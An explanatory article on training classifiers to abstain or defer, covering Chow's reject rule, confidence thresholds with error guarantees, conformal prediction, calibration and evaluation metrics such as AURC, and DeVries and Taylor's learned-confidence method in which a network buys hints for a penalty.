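# Training classifiers to abstain or ask for help, and using their requests to detect out-of-distribution data

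## When a classifier should decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list. It might assign a photograph to a species, a scan to a diagnosis, or a handwritten mark to one of the ten digits. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. An ordinary classifier names a class for every input, including those it will probably get wrong, but a classifier can instead be allowed to decline. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) counts a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that read characters among the founding works on this idea.

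A classifier abstains, or refuses, when it gives no class label for an input. It defers when it abstains and passes the input to a designated expert, human or machine, such as a radiologist or a larger and slower model. Medical researchers now use deferral. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, evaluates a classifier of cervical smears that keeps its most confident predictions and defers the rest. Abstaining too often is a problem because an expert's time costs money and a classifier that refuses every input is useless, even though it makes no mistakes.

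A classifier that can abstain needs a way to decide when to do so. The builder can set a confidence threshold below which it declines to answer, or train it to abstain, for instance by letting the network receive hints about the right answer in exchange for a penalty. The builder may also want to use refusals to detect inputs unlike the training data, but must first test whether refusals indicate such inputs. Finally, a person or another system has to handle the inputs that the classifier turns away.

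### From an image to a probability

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. For each image it computes ten raw numbers, one per digit, which researchers call logits. A formula named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(digit i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_9)]

The network names the digit with the highest probability. That highest probability is the softmax score, the most common measure of a classifier's confidence.

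The ten probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no eleventh output for "none of these", so the top digit's score can never fall below 0.1. The formula also depends only on the differences between logits. If an image produces a logit of 6 for the digit 1 and 0 for each of the others, the score is 403 / (403 + 9), or about 0.98. An image with a logit of −4 for the digit 1 and −10 for each of the others gets the same score, although every logit is 10 lower and the evidence for every digit is therefore much weaker. As a result, the classifier can label a mark "1" with high confidence even if the mark resembles a 1 only faintly and the other digits not at all.

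Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. The network may label an airplane as one or the other with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals in the training pictures. The softmax score indicates which known label fits best, but it was not designed to indicate whether any of them fits.

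### Ambiguous inputs and novel inputs

A classifier that reads handwritten digits has good reason to decline to answer in two situations. The first is when a blurred digit could be a 3 or an 8. This input is ambiguous but familiar, or in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data. The second is when the image shows the letter K. This input is novel, or out-of-distribution, because it comes from a different source.

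Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the two responses ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, and the causes they list have little in common. Ambiguity arises where the input lacks the information that would decide the matter, or where the chosen type of model is too simple to capture the true rule. Collecting more data of the same kind often does not help. Novelty arises because no training set covers every situation, because sensors break, because the world drifts away from the data, or because somebody constructs an input to mislead the classifier. (Much of the literature speaks instead of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data can. The pairs roughly match.)

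A cut-off on a single confidence score catches ambiguous inputs more reliably than unfamiliar ones. For example, a network trained to tell 3s from 8s will see some 3s and 8s that look alike. It minimises its training loss by splitting the probability between the two digits in proportion to how often each label occurs among similar images. A blurred digit therefore tends to score near 0.5, and a cut-off at, say, 0.6 rejects it. Nothing in the training set constrains the output for a letter K, so its score may be low or high, and the same cut-off may accept it.

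Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained networks on a mix of ordinary handwritten digits and deliberately ambiguous ones, then tested them on pictures of clothing. They measured softmax entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but its values for clothing were arbitrary and overlapped with those for digits. The same clothing image could get a low value from one network and a high value from another trained on the same data.

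An early test in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gave a similar result with letters. The network was trained to read digits and had an error rate of 1.69%. Its confidence, measured by its softmax score, averaged 86% on the digits it misread, but 92% on letters in printed typefaces and 91% on random noise.

The score still carries some information about novelty, because correctly read digits tend to score even higher than novel inputs, and a detector can use that gap. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that in common image tests, a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one between 75% and 99% of the time. One reason it gives is that a deep network learns to respond to the features that distinguish its own classes, and novel images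 tend to produce weaker responses or odd combinations of them. This tendency is not guaranteed to hold for the next kind of novel input.

Familiar images can also get low scores. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, this happens with the many photographs that contain objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of unknown classes, the familiar image scored higher only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

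This distinction matters because ambiguous and novel inputs often call for different actions. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, study facial expressions, which human judges frequently disagree about. They argue that a system should report an ambiguous face as ambiguous, but reject a corrupted image or send it to a person. They trained five networks, using the average uncertainty within each network to measure ambiguity and the disagreement among the networks to measure novelty. At the same rejection rate for novel images, this kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous familiar faces as a single score did. The novelty measure was still fairly weak. Even with the heaviest corruption, the networks disagreed more on a corrupted image than on a clean one only about 70% of the time. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022),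 in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, looked at whether different measures were suited to ambiguity and novelty across a broad set of image tests, and found no clear division.

### Two kinds of shift

Novel inputs also differ in whether a right answer exists. In a new-class shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the model knows. In a covariate shift, the input belongs to a known class but looks different from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data and a corrupted photograph of a bear are both covariate shifts. A meerkat and a house number are both new-class shifts, though the house number is much less like the training images. For the digit reader, the letter K is a new-class shift and a typed 9 is a covariate shift.

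A classifier is always right to decline an input from a new class, since any answer it gave would be wrong, but under covariate shift it may decline an input it would have classified correctly. Li and colleagues argue that users often want a classifier to cope with noisy images or scans from another hospital, and gain little from being told only that the images are different. There is also no clear point at which a slightly unusual photograph becomes novel. Detecting novel inputs is therefore a different task from detecting mistakes, even when both use the same score.

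### Measuring a refusal

The table lists ten made-up images for the digit reader, in order of softmax score. Six are familiar and four are novel. The last column gives the error rate if the network answers each row's image and all those above it, and refuses the rest.

| Image | Answer | Score | Right? | Source | Error rate down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 1 | 0.99 | yes | familiar | 0% |
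| Letter l | 1 | 0.97 | no | novel (new class) | 50% |
| Clear 0 | 0 | 0.96 | yes | familiar | 33% |
| Clear 7 | 7 | 0.94 | yes | familiar | 25% |
| Clear 4 | 4 | 0.90 | yes | familiar | 20% |
| Letter B | 8 | 0.85 | no | novel (new class) | 33% |
| Slanted 6 | 6 | 0.80 | yes | familiar | 29% |
| Typed 9 | 9 | 0.70 | yes | novel (covariate) | 25% |
| Blurred 3 | 8 | 0.52 | no | familiar | 33% |
| Letter K | 2 | 0.40 | no | novel (new class) | 40% |

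Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. With no refusals, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%. A cut-off at 0.60 refuses the blurred 3 and the K, which lowers coverage to 80% and selective risk to 25%. The remaining errors are the letters l and B, which the model still answers. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 leaves three answers, one of them wrong, so selective risk rises to 33%. To refuse the l as well, the builder would have to refuse everything except the clear 1.

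Declining to answer some inputs usually improves a classifier's accuracy more when the data is familiar. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, took a network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes with an error rate of about 29%. When it answered only the half of the photographs on which it was more confident, its error rate on that half was about 6%.

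**AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, and lower is better. Here it is the mean of the last column, 0.289. A score that ranked all six right answers above all four wrong ones would reach 0.113, the lowest AURC possible with four mistakes. AURC depends on both how often the classifier is right and how well the score orders its answers. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it for that reason, since training a classifier to refuse can also change how many mistakes it makes.

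AURC gives very heavy weight to confident mistakes. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that it equals a weighted sum of the errors, with weights that depend only on rank. By their formula, the letter l contributes 0.193 of the 0.289, and the letter K contributes 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this excessive and propose dividing the accepted errors by all inputs, including refused ones, before averaging. That gives 0.17 here, and the l then counts nine times as much as the K instead of nineteen times. Their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets.

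Studies also calculate AURC in different ways, so its values are comparable only when the method is the same. The Pap smear study integrates the curve with the trapezoidal rule from its lowest coverage level upwards, which would change 0.289 to 0.298.

**AUROC** is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the familiar image scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Some papers also use the name for comparing right answers with wrong ones, which here gives 17 of 24, or 0.71, so readers have to check which comparison a paper reports.

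**False acceptance at 95%**, or FPR at 95% TPR in papers, is the share of novel inputs that a classifier accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With six familiar images, 95% means all six, so the cut-off has to drop to 0.52. The classifier then accepts three of the four novel images, or 75%. One of them is the typed 9, which the network reads correctly, so this "false" acceptance does no harm. The measure is also demanding in practice. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found an average false acceptance rate above 60% with softmax and similar scores.

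**Calibration.** A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score near 0.8 are correct. Ten images allow only a rough check using averages. On the six familiar images, the mean score is 0.85, close to the 0.83 share of correct answers. On the four novel images, the mean score is 0.73, but the share of correct answers is only 0.25. A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar data can still be overconfident on novel data.

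Calibration also doesn't determine how well a score sorts inputs. Squaring every score in the table lowers the overall mean from 0.80 to 0.68, which is nearer to the true success rate of 0.60. But the images stay in the same order, so AURC, AUROC and false acceptance at 95% don't change. Rabanser concludes more generally that a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot repair errors in that order. Only the order matters for refusal, because a cut-off just divides the ranked list at some point.

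## The baseline: refusing below a confidence threshold

The simplest way to let a classifier decline is to train it as usual and refuse every input on which its confidence falls below a cut-off. The reasoning behind the cut-off predates deep networks. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) looked for the way to read smudged and badly printed characters with the lowest expected loss, given a loss for each outcome. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for refusing and relates its error rate to its refusal rate.

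### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs d. If an image belongs to class i with probability p_i, then answering "i" costs 1 − p_i on average. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, at a cost of 1 − p_max. Refusing is cheaper still if d is less than that, which gives the rule:

refuse when p_max < 1 − d

If paying someone to type in a digit costs a fifth as much as the digit reader misreading it, then d is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.8. This example treats the softmax scores of the six familiar images in the earlier table as true probabilities. Answering the blurred 3, which scores 0.52, would cost 0.48 on average, so the reader refuses it at a cost of 0.2. It answers the other five, at an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.41. The total is 0.61, compared with 0.89 for answering all six images and 1.20 for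 refusing them all.

The same sum predicts the error rate before anyone has checked an answer, but only if the probabilities are right. Here the predicted rate is 0.41 / 5, or about 8%.

With ten classes, p_max is never below 0.1, so refusing is never worthwhile when the cost d is 0.9 or more. With two classes, that limit is 0.5. The cost can vary from one input to the next, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A hospital might set a higher d at night, when fewer radiologists are on duty.

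Chow's rule doesn't require a precise probability for every input. With two classes and d = 0.2, the classifier refuses when the probability of the first class is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so a method can learn which side of each cut-off an input falls on without estimating the probability itself.

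Errors in the scores matter when they occur near the cut-off or move a score across it. The letter l in the earlier table has a score of 0.97, so under Chow's rule the reader answers "1" with an estimated error probability of 0.03, although that answer is certain to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

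Separate limits also help when one class is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of only 1%, but it misses every ill patient. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, therefore set a separate error limit for each of two classes. They train one rule to mark patients who could be healthy and another to mark those who could be ill, and each rule may miss only a chosen share of its own class. The classifier abstains on patients whom both rules mark, and training makes that overlap as small as possible. With limited data, the refusal rate exceeds the best achievable rate by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

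### A threshold for a chosen error rate

In practice nobody knows the true class probabilities, so builders put the softmax score in their place. Hendrycks and Gimpel used that score to flag both mistakes and novel inputs, and it became the usual baseline. The builder still has to choose the cut-off, and costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. What is one unnecessary handover worth, compared with one mistake? They let the user name a maximum error rate instead, and search for the cut-off as follows:

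1. Run the trained network on labelled images that it has not trained on, and sort them by softmax score.
2. Try a cut-off in the middle of the list, and count the answers above it and the mistakes among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given so few mistakes.
4. If that rate is below the target, lower the cut-off so that the network answers more. Otherwise raise it. Then repeat with the remaining half of the list.

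Step 3 carries the guarantee. With k mistakes in n answers, the bound b is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes if the true error rate were b, and δ is the risk of failure that the user accepts. Because the search tries several cut-offs, the method divides δ by the number of tries. If δ is 0.001, the search takes 13 steps, and the network makes no mistakes in 1,000 answers, the bound is 0.94%, so 1,000 images without a mistake are barely enough to guarantee an error rate below 1%. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the guarantee and specifies that the probability refers to the draw of the labelled sample, so an unlucky sample can still produce a cut-off that misses the target.

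Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that got about 6.5% of them wrong. They used roughly 5,000 images to choose the cut-off and another 5,000 to test it. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

But the bound they report for this case, 0.99%, looks too low. Their figures imply about 31 mistakes in 3,900 answers on the images used to choose the cut-off, and the formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts. This doesn't affect the test result, but a builder who needs the guarantee should recalculate the bound.

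The search works with any confidence score, but the network answers fewer inputs if the score is poor. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a dropout score, computed by running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varies. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the softmax score. On ImageNet, when the network answered 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the dropout score.

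### Refusing when more than one label remains

Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. It outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability 1 − ε. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets to build a two-class classifier that answers only when the set contains exactly one label, and otherwise refuses.

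The method needs a measure of how strange an example is, such as its distance from the nearest training example with the same label. To decide whether "ill" belongs in a patient's set, the predictor provisionally gives the patient that label and compares the patient's strangeness with that of earlier examples. Suppose there are 99 earlier examples, and only 3 of the 100, counting the patient, are at least as strange as the patient. That share, 0.03, is below ε = 0.05, so the predictor leaves "ill" out of the set. It then does the same test for "healthy".

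If both labels remain in the prediction set, the classifier can't distinguish between them, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the refusal ambiguity rejection. If neither remains, the patient resembles neither class, and they call it novelty rejection. Whether an empty set catches novel inputs depends on the measure of strangeness. Distance to the training data may work, but a measure based on the softmax score will miss a letter that the network classifies as a digit with high confidence.

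The promise of 1 − ε applies to the sets, and the answers can have a higher error rate than ε. A set with both labels always contains the right one and an empty set never does, so all remaining errors fall on the single-label sets:

error rate of the answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets)

Suppose that ε is 0.05 and that 1,000 patients produce 10 empty sets, 500 single labels and 490 pairs. The expected number of errors is 50. The empty sets account for 10 of these, and the other 40 fall on the 500 single labels, for an error rate of 8%. The builder can estimate this rate from the counts, without labels for the new patients. The formula is exact when the predictor receives each true label before the next case. With a fixed calibration sample, the formula needs a correction, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say earlier papers left out.

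Some refusal rates may be impossible to achieve. In one of the paper's tests, on a small chemical dataset with 100 training examples, at most about 40% of the prediction sets held a single label at any ε, so the classifier had to refuse at least about 60% of its inputs.

Both guarantees assume familiar data. Geifman and El-Yaniv require the labelled sample and the later inputs to be independent draws from the same source. Conformal prediction makes the slightly weaker assumption that every order of the examples is equally probable, but a batch of letters arriving after thousands of digits violates that too. Suppose a digit reader has an error rate of 1% on the familiar images it answers, and 5% of all the images it answers are letters. Every letter it answers is an error, so the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6% instead of 1%. Chow's rule on the familiar classes is no longer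 the best one either, because the best rule then also depends on how probable the input is under each source.

### What calibration changes

The digit reader above used a cut-off of 0.8 because the scores were supposed to be true probabilities. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual repair is temperature scaling. The builder divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

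p(class i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The builder picks T on held-out labelled data so that confidence matches accuracy as well as possible. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme. In the earlier example, where the logit is 6 for the digit 1 and 0 for each of the other nine digits, the score for the digit 1 is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.69 at T = 2. The network's answer stays the same because the largest logit is still the largest after dividing by T.

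A correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which images the classifier refuses at a given coverage, but it can change which ones it refuses at a fixed cut-off. Under Chow's rule with a cut-off of 0.8, the classifier answers the seven images in the earlier table that score at least 0.8. If all ten scores are squared, it answers only five, and lowering the cut-off to 0.64 brings back the original seven. Calibration is therefore useful to a builder who derives the cut-off from a cost, but a builder who finds the cut-off on held-out data, for a target coverage or error rate, gains nothing from a correction that preserves order.

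Temperature scaling doesn't always preserve order, though. With two classes it does, because the score depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by T leaves the larger gap larger. With three classes the score depends on two gaps. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give this example:

| Input | Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 3 |
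|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 3 changes which input the classifier would refuse first, from B to A. Input A has two classes with logits moderately below the top one, and the higher temperature increases the weight of both relative to the top class. Input B has one class nearly tied with the top class, so its relative weight can hardly grow, and another so far below that its weight stays small even at T = 3.

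Rabanser and Papernot consider such swaps very rare because the two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since in their example the scores cross at a temperature of about 1.72 and the order stays reversed at every higher temperature. How often swaps happen has to be measured in experiments, and in theirs the effect on refusal was tiny.

A builder can also choose the temperature T to improve the ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) tunes T on held-out data to minimise AURC directly, ignoring calibration. Temperature doesn't affect the ranking from scores computed without the softmax, such as the largest logit or the difference between the two largest, because dividing every score by the same T doesn't change their order.

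Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning groups inputs with similar scores and gives every input in a group the same score. This can improve calibration, but the classifier can no longer rank inputs within a group. If the cut-off falls within a group, the classifier has to choose which of those inputs to refuse more or less at random.

### How far a real classifier is from a perfect refuser

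Imagine a classifier that refuses all its mistakes before it refuses a single right answer. If its accuracy without refusals is a, then at coverage c its accuracy is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap as the difference between this ideal and a real classifier of the same accuracy. In the table of ten images, the accuracy a is 0.6. At 80% coverage the ideal accuracy is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%, and the digit reader reaches it because the two images it refuses are both mistakes. At 60% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100% and the reader's is 67%, a gap of 33 percentage points. The average gap over all coverage levels is the AURC minus the lowest AURC possible with the same mistakes, which is 0.289 − 0.113 = 0.176 for the ten images.

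They trace the gap to five sources:

- Noise in the labels. If a blurred digit is a 3 half the time and an 8 the other half, no score can reveal in advance whether the answer "3" will be right.
- A model that is too simple to capture the true rule.
- Ranking error, the accuracy that the classifier loses by answering the wrong inputs. It is the average chance of being right on the best possible selection, minus the average chance on the actual one.
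- A finite sample. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many.
- Imperfect training, and differences between the training data and the data in use.

The five terms add up to an upper limit on the gap. They interact, since a better model usually ranks its answers better too. The list is more useful for finding what to fix than for splitting a measured gap into exact shares.

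To see which remedies help, Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared the plain softmax score with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training, and an ensemble of five networks trained from different random starts. Self-adaptive training changes the training labels of uncertain images and adds a class for abstaining. The figures below come from the version in Rabanser's thesis. Each cell lists the average gap, then the calibration error, which is the typical difference between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both.

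| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the small network's calibration error but left its gap unchanged. The ensemble reduced the gap in every column, but it required training and running five networks. Self-adaptive training helped somewhat less. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 gave the largest improvement in the table, cutting the gap from 0.086 to 0.033 with the plain softmax score. If a model is weak, using a better one is probably the first thing to try.

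Rabanser and Papernot also tested a network on the photographs whose labels people disagreed about most, and its accuracy dropped at every level of coverage. Corrupted photographs widened the gap too. On CIFAR-10, Rabanser reports an average gap of 0.004 for clean images and 0.106 for the most heavily corrupted ones. The ideal already accounts for the lower accuracy on corrupted images, so the wider gap means the classifier had also become worse at identifying its own mistakes.

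A builder can check how much the ranking could still improve. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict, from the main network's internal features, whether the main network's answer would be wrong. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the main network's confidence score does, the features contain useful information that is missing from the score. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost no advantage as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it gained a large advantage over the plain and temperature-scaled softmax scores, but hardly any over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a harder task, telling apart 196 car models, its advantage was small over the ensemble but not over the other methods.

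### A rounding error that spoils the ranking

Rounding can also make softmax scores rank images badly. Numbers stored in 32 bits have about seven significant digits, so when the top logit leads the others by roughly 17 or more, the score rounds to exactly 1. An image with a lead of 18 then gets the same score as an image with a lead of 25.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the rounding problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space, and found that it persisted at the standard 32. Accurate, very confident networks are most at risk. On CIFAR-10, they tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with an accuracy of 98.76%. Rounding affected about 82% of its scores at 32 bits. Its AUROC for right against wrong answers was 85.85% at 32 bits, compared with 94.90% at 64 bits, and its AURC was more than three times as high at 32 bits as at 64. An older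 convolutional network had the same AUROC of 93.73% on these images at both 32 and 64 bits.

Such an error can make a new method look better than the softmax baseline only because rounding has spoiled the baseline's ranking. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. At T = 2, a lead of 18 becomes 9, and the score is about 0.9999, which is easily distinguishable from 1 in 32 bits.

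## Training a network to ask for hints

A softmax score comes from a network trained only to predict the right class. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add a second output to the network and train it to estimate confidence directly. This is difficult because the training set has labels for the classes but not for confidence, and nobody can say what the right confidence for a particular photograph is.

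They get around this with a method they explain by comparing it to an exam. A student may ask for hints but loses a few marks for each one. The best strategy is to answer the easy questions unaided and ask for hints on those the student would probably get wrong. An examiner can then estimate how confident the student was about each question by counting the hints. The method gives a network the same choice during training. It can receive part of the right answer in exchange for a penalty, and its learned confidence is the share of the answer it does without.

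### The extra output and the loss

The last layer of a classifier turns a list of internal features into one logit per class. DeVries and Taylor feed the same features into a second, parallel branch of one or more fully connected layers, which produces a single number s. A sigmoid function then squeezes s into the range from 0 to 1:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

This c is the learned confidence. The branch adds very little computation, and training it requires neither confidence labels nor examples of novel data.

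During training, the method mixes the right answer into the network's prediction:

p′_i = c · p_i + (1 − c) · y_i

Here p_i is the softmax probability of class i, and y_i is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. Suppose the digit reader is given a blurred 3 and assigns a probability of 0.52 to 8 and 0.20 to 3. If c is 0.5, the mixed prediction gives 0.26 to 8 and 0.60 to 3. If c is 1, the prediction doesn't change, and if c is 0, the mixed prediction is the right answer.

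The loss for one image is

loss = −log p′(right class) − λ log c

with natural logarithms. The first term is the ordinary training loss, calculated on the mixed prediction. The second is the penalty for hints, and λ sets their price. Without the penalty, the network could reach a loss of zero by outputting c = 0 for every image and learning nothing. With it, the network lowers its total loss only if c is low on the images it would get wrong and high on the rest.

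### How much help is worth its price

The table shows the loss at λ = 0.3 for two images. The network gives the right class a probability of 0.2 on one and 0.9 on the other.

| c | Mixed probability, p = 0.2 | Loss, p = 0.2 | Mixed probability, p = 0.9 | Loss, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
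| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

On the first image, hints can cut the loss by more than half, but past a certain point, more help adds more to the loss than it removes. On the second image, any hint increases the loss.

DeVries and Taylor leave it to gradient descent to find c, but for a fixed prediction the best value is easy to derive. Write p for the probability of the right class. Since y is 1 for that class, its mixed probability is 1 − c(1 − p), and the loss is

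−log[1 − c(1 − p)] − λ log c

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

(1 − p) / [1 − c(1 − p)] = λ / c

and solving for c gives

best c = λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − p)], or 1 if that is smaller

For p = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the best c is 0.3 / (1.3 × 0.8), or 0.29. For p = 0.9, the fraction is 2.3, so the best c is 1.

The formula also implies that a hint is worth taking, meaning the best c is below 1, only when p is below 1 / (1 + λ), which is 0.77 at λ = 0.3. Below that point, the best hint is just large enough to raise the mixed probability to 0.77. This resembles Chow's rule with a penalty for refusing of λ / (1 + λ), or 0.23. But Chow's rule uses the probability of the class the network chose, while p is the probability of the correct class.

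That difference is the reason for having a second output. Suppose the digit reader misreads a smudged 7 as a 1, giving a probability of 0.97 to the 1 and 0.02 to the 7. The softmax score is 0.97, but the best c is 0.24. Training on such mistakes pushes c down even where the softmax score is high. However, the network has to produce c without the label, so it can only learn a value that suits all the images it does not distinguish from one another.

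The value of c also depends on λ, the penalty for hints. At λ = 0.1, the best c for p = 0.2 is 0.11 instead of 0.29. A learned confidence of 0.29 therefore doesn't mean a 29% chance of being right, so a builder can't put it directly into Chow's rule and has to choose the cut-off using held-out data.

### Three faults and their repairs

DeVries and Taylor found that this loss alone didn't work reliably across datasets and networks, and they added three repairs.

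As training progressed, c often drifted to 1 for every image, so it no longer distinguished one image from another. Judging by the formula, this happens because once the network gives the right class a probability above 0.77 on nearly all its training images, hints at λ = 0.3 rarely reduce the total loss. To prevent this, the builder chooses a budget β for the average value of −log c. After each update of the network's weights, the training program raises λ if the average is above β, which increases the penalty for hints, and lowers λ if the average is below β. DeVries and Taylor used β = 0.3 for all their image classifiers. They chose it so that the best cut-off for detecting novel images would fall near c = 0.5, which users find easy to interpret. They report that detection worked about equally well with any β between about 0.1 and 1.0.

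The second fault was lower classification accuracy. Instead of learning a complicated boundary between classes, the network could ask for hints and accept the penalty. Some of this is useful, because it makes the network ignore outliers and mislabelled images, but it can go too far. In ordinary training, the gradient that pushes up the right class's logit has size 1 − p. When the value of c that minimizes the loss is below 1, using that value shrinks the gradient to λp. The network then learns least from its worst mistakes, which normally change it most. With λ = 0.3, the gradient is 0.06 instead of 0.8 for an image with p = 0.2, and 0.003 instead of 0.99 for an image with p = 0.01.

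DeVries and Taylor therefore give hints with only 50% probability, for example by mixing in the right answer for half of each batch. The images without hints produce their full gradient and keep moving the boundary, while those with hints still train the confidence output.

Large networks trained on small datasets caused another problem, because they learned to classify every training image correctly. Without mistakes to learn from, a network can't learn what a difficult image looks like, and it gives low confidence to images it should classify easily. The budget probably contributes, since λ keeps falling until the network takes enough hints to use up the budget. If every training image had p = 0.999, λ would have to fall to about 0.0007 before the average penalty reached 0.3, and the network would be taking hints on images it could already classify.

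DeVries and Taylor fix this by making the training images harder to classify. They randomly crop and flip the images and apply Cutout, their earlier technique, which masks a random region of each image. They suggest that stopping the training early may also work.

### One training step

With the repairs in place, each step of training goes as follows:

1. Crop, flip and mask the images in the batch, and compute p and c for each.
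2. Pick about half of the images at random to receive hints. For the rest, use 1 in place of c when mixing.
3. Calculate the average loss on the mixed predictions, add λ times the average of −log c, and update the weights.
4. Raise λ slightly if the average of −log c is above β, and lower it slightly if it is below.

DeVries and Taylor otherwise kept the usual settings for each network. For example, they trained a WideResNet for 200 passes over the data in batches of 128 images.

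The network receives no hints after training, since nobody knows the right answer for a new image. It outputs p and c. The class with the highest p is still the prediction, and c serves only as a score for deciding whether to trust that prediction.

With the repairs, the extra output had little effect on accuracy. DeVries and Taylor trained three kinds of network with and without it, five times each. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points for all three, for example from 3.25% to 3.46% for the WideResNet. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the error rate fell by about 0.1 points.

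### What to check in published code

Implementations of this loss differ in ways that change how many hints the network takes. One difference is whether the penalty applies to images without hints. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, write out the 50% rule as equations and apply the penalty to every c, including those that the mixture ignores. The penalty then applies every time, but hints reduce the loss only half the time, which has the same effect as doubling λ. For p = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the best c becomes 0.6 / (1.6 × 0.8), or 0.47.

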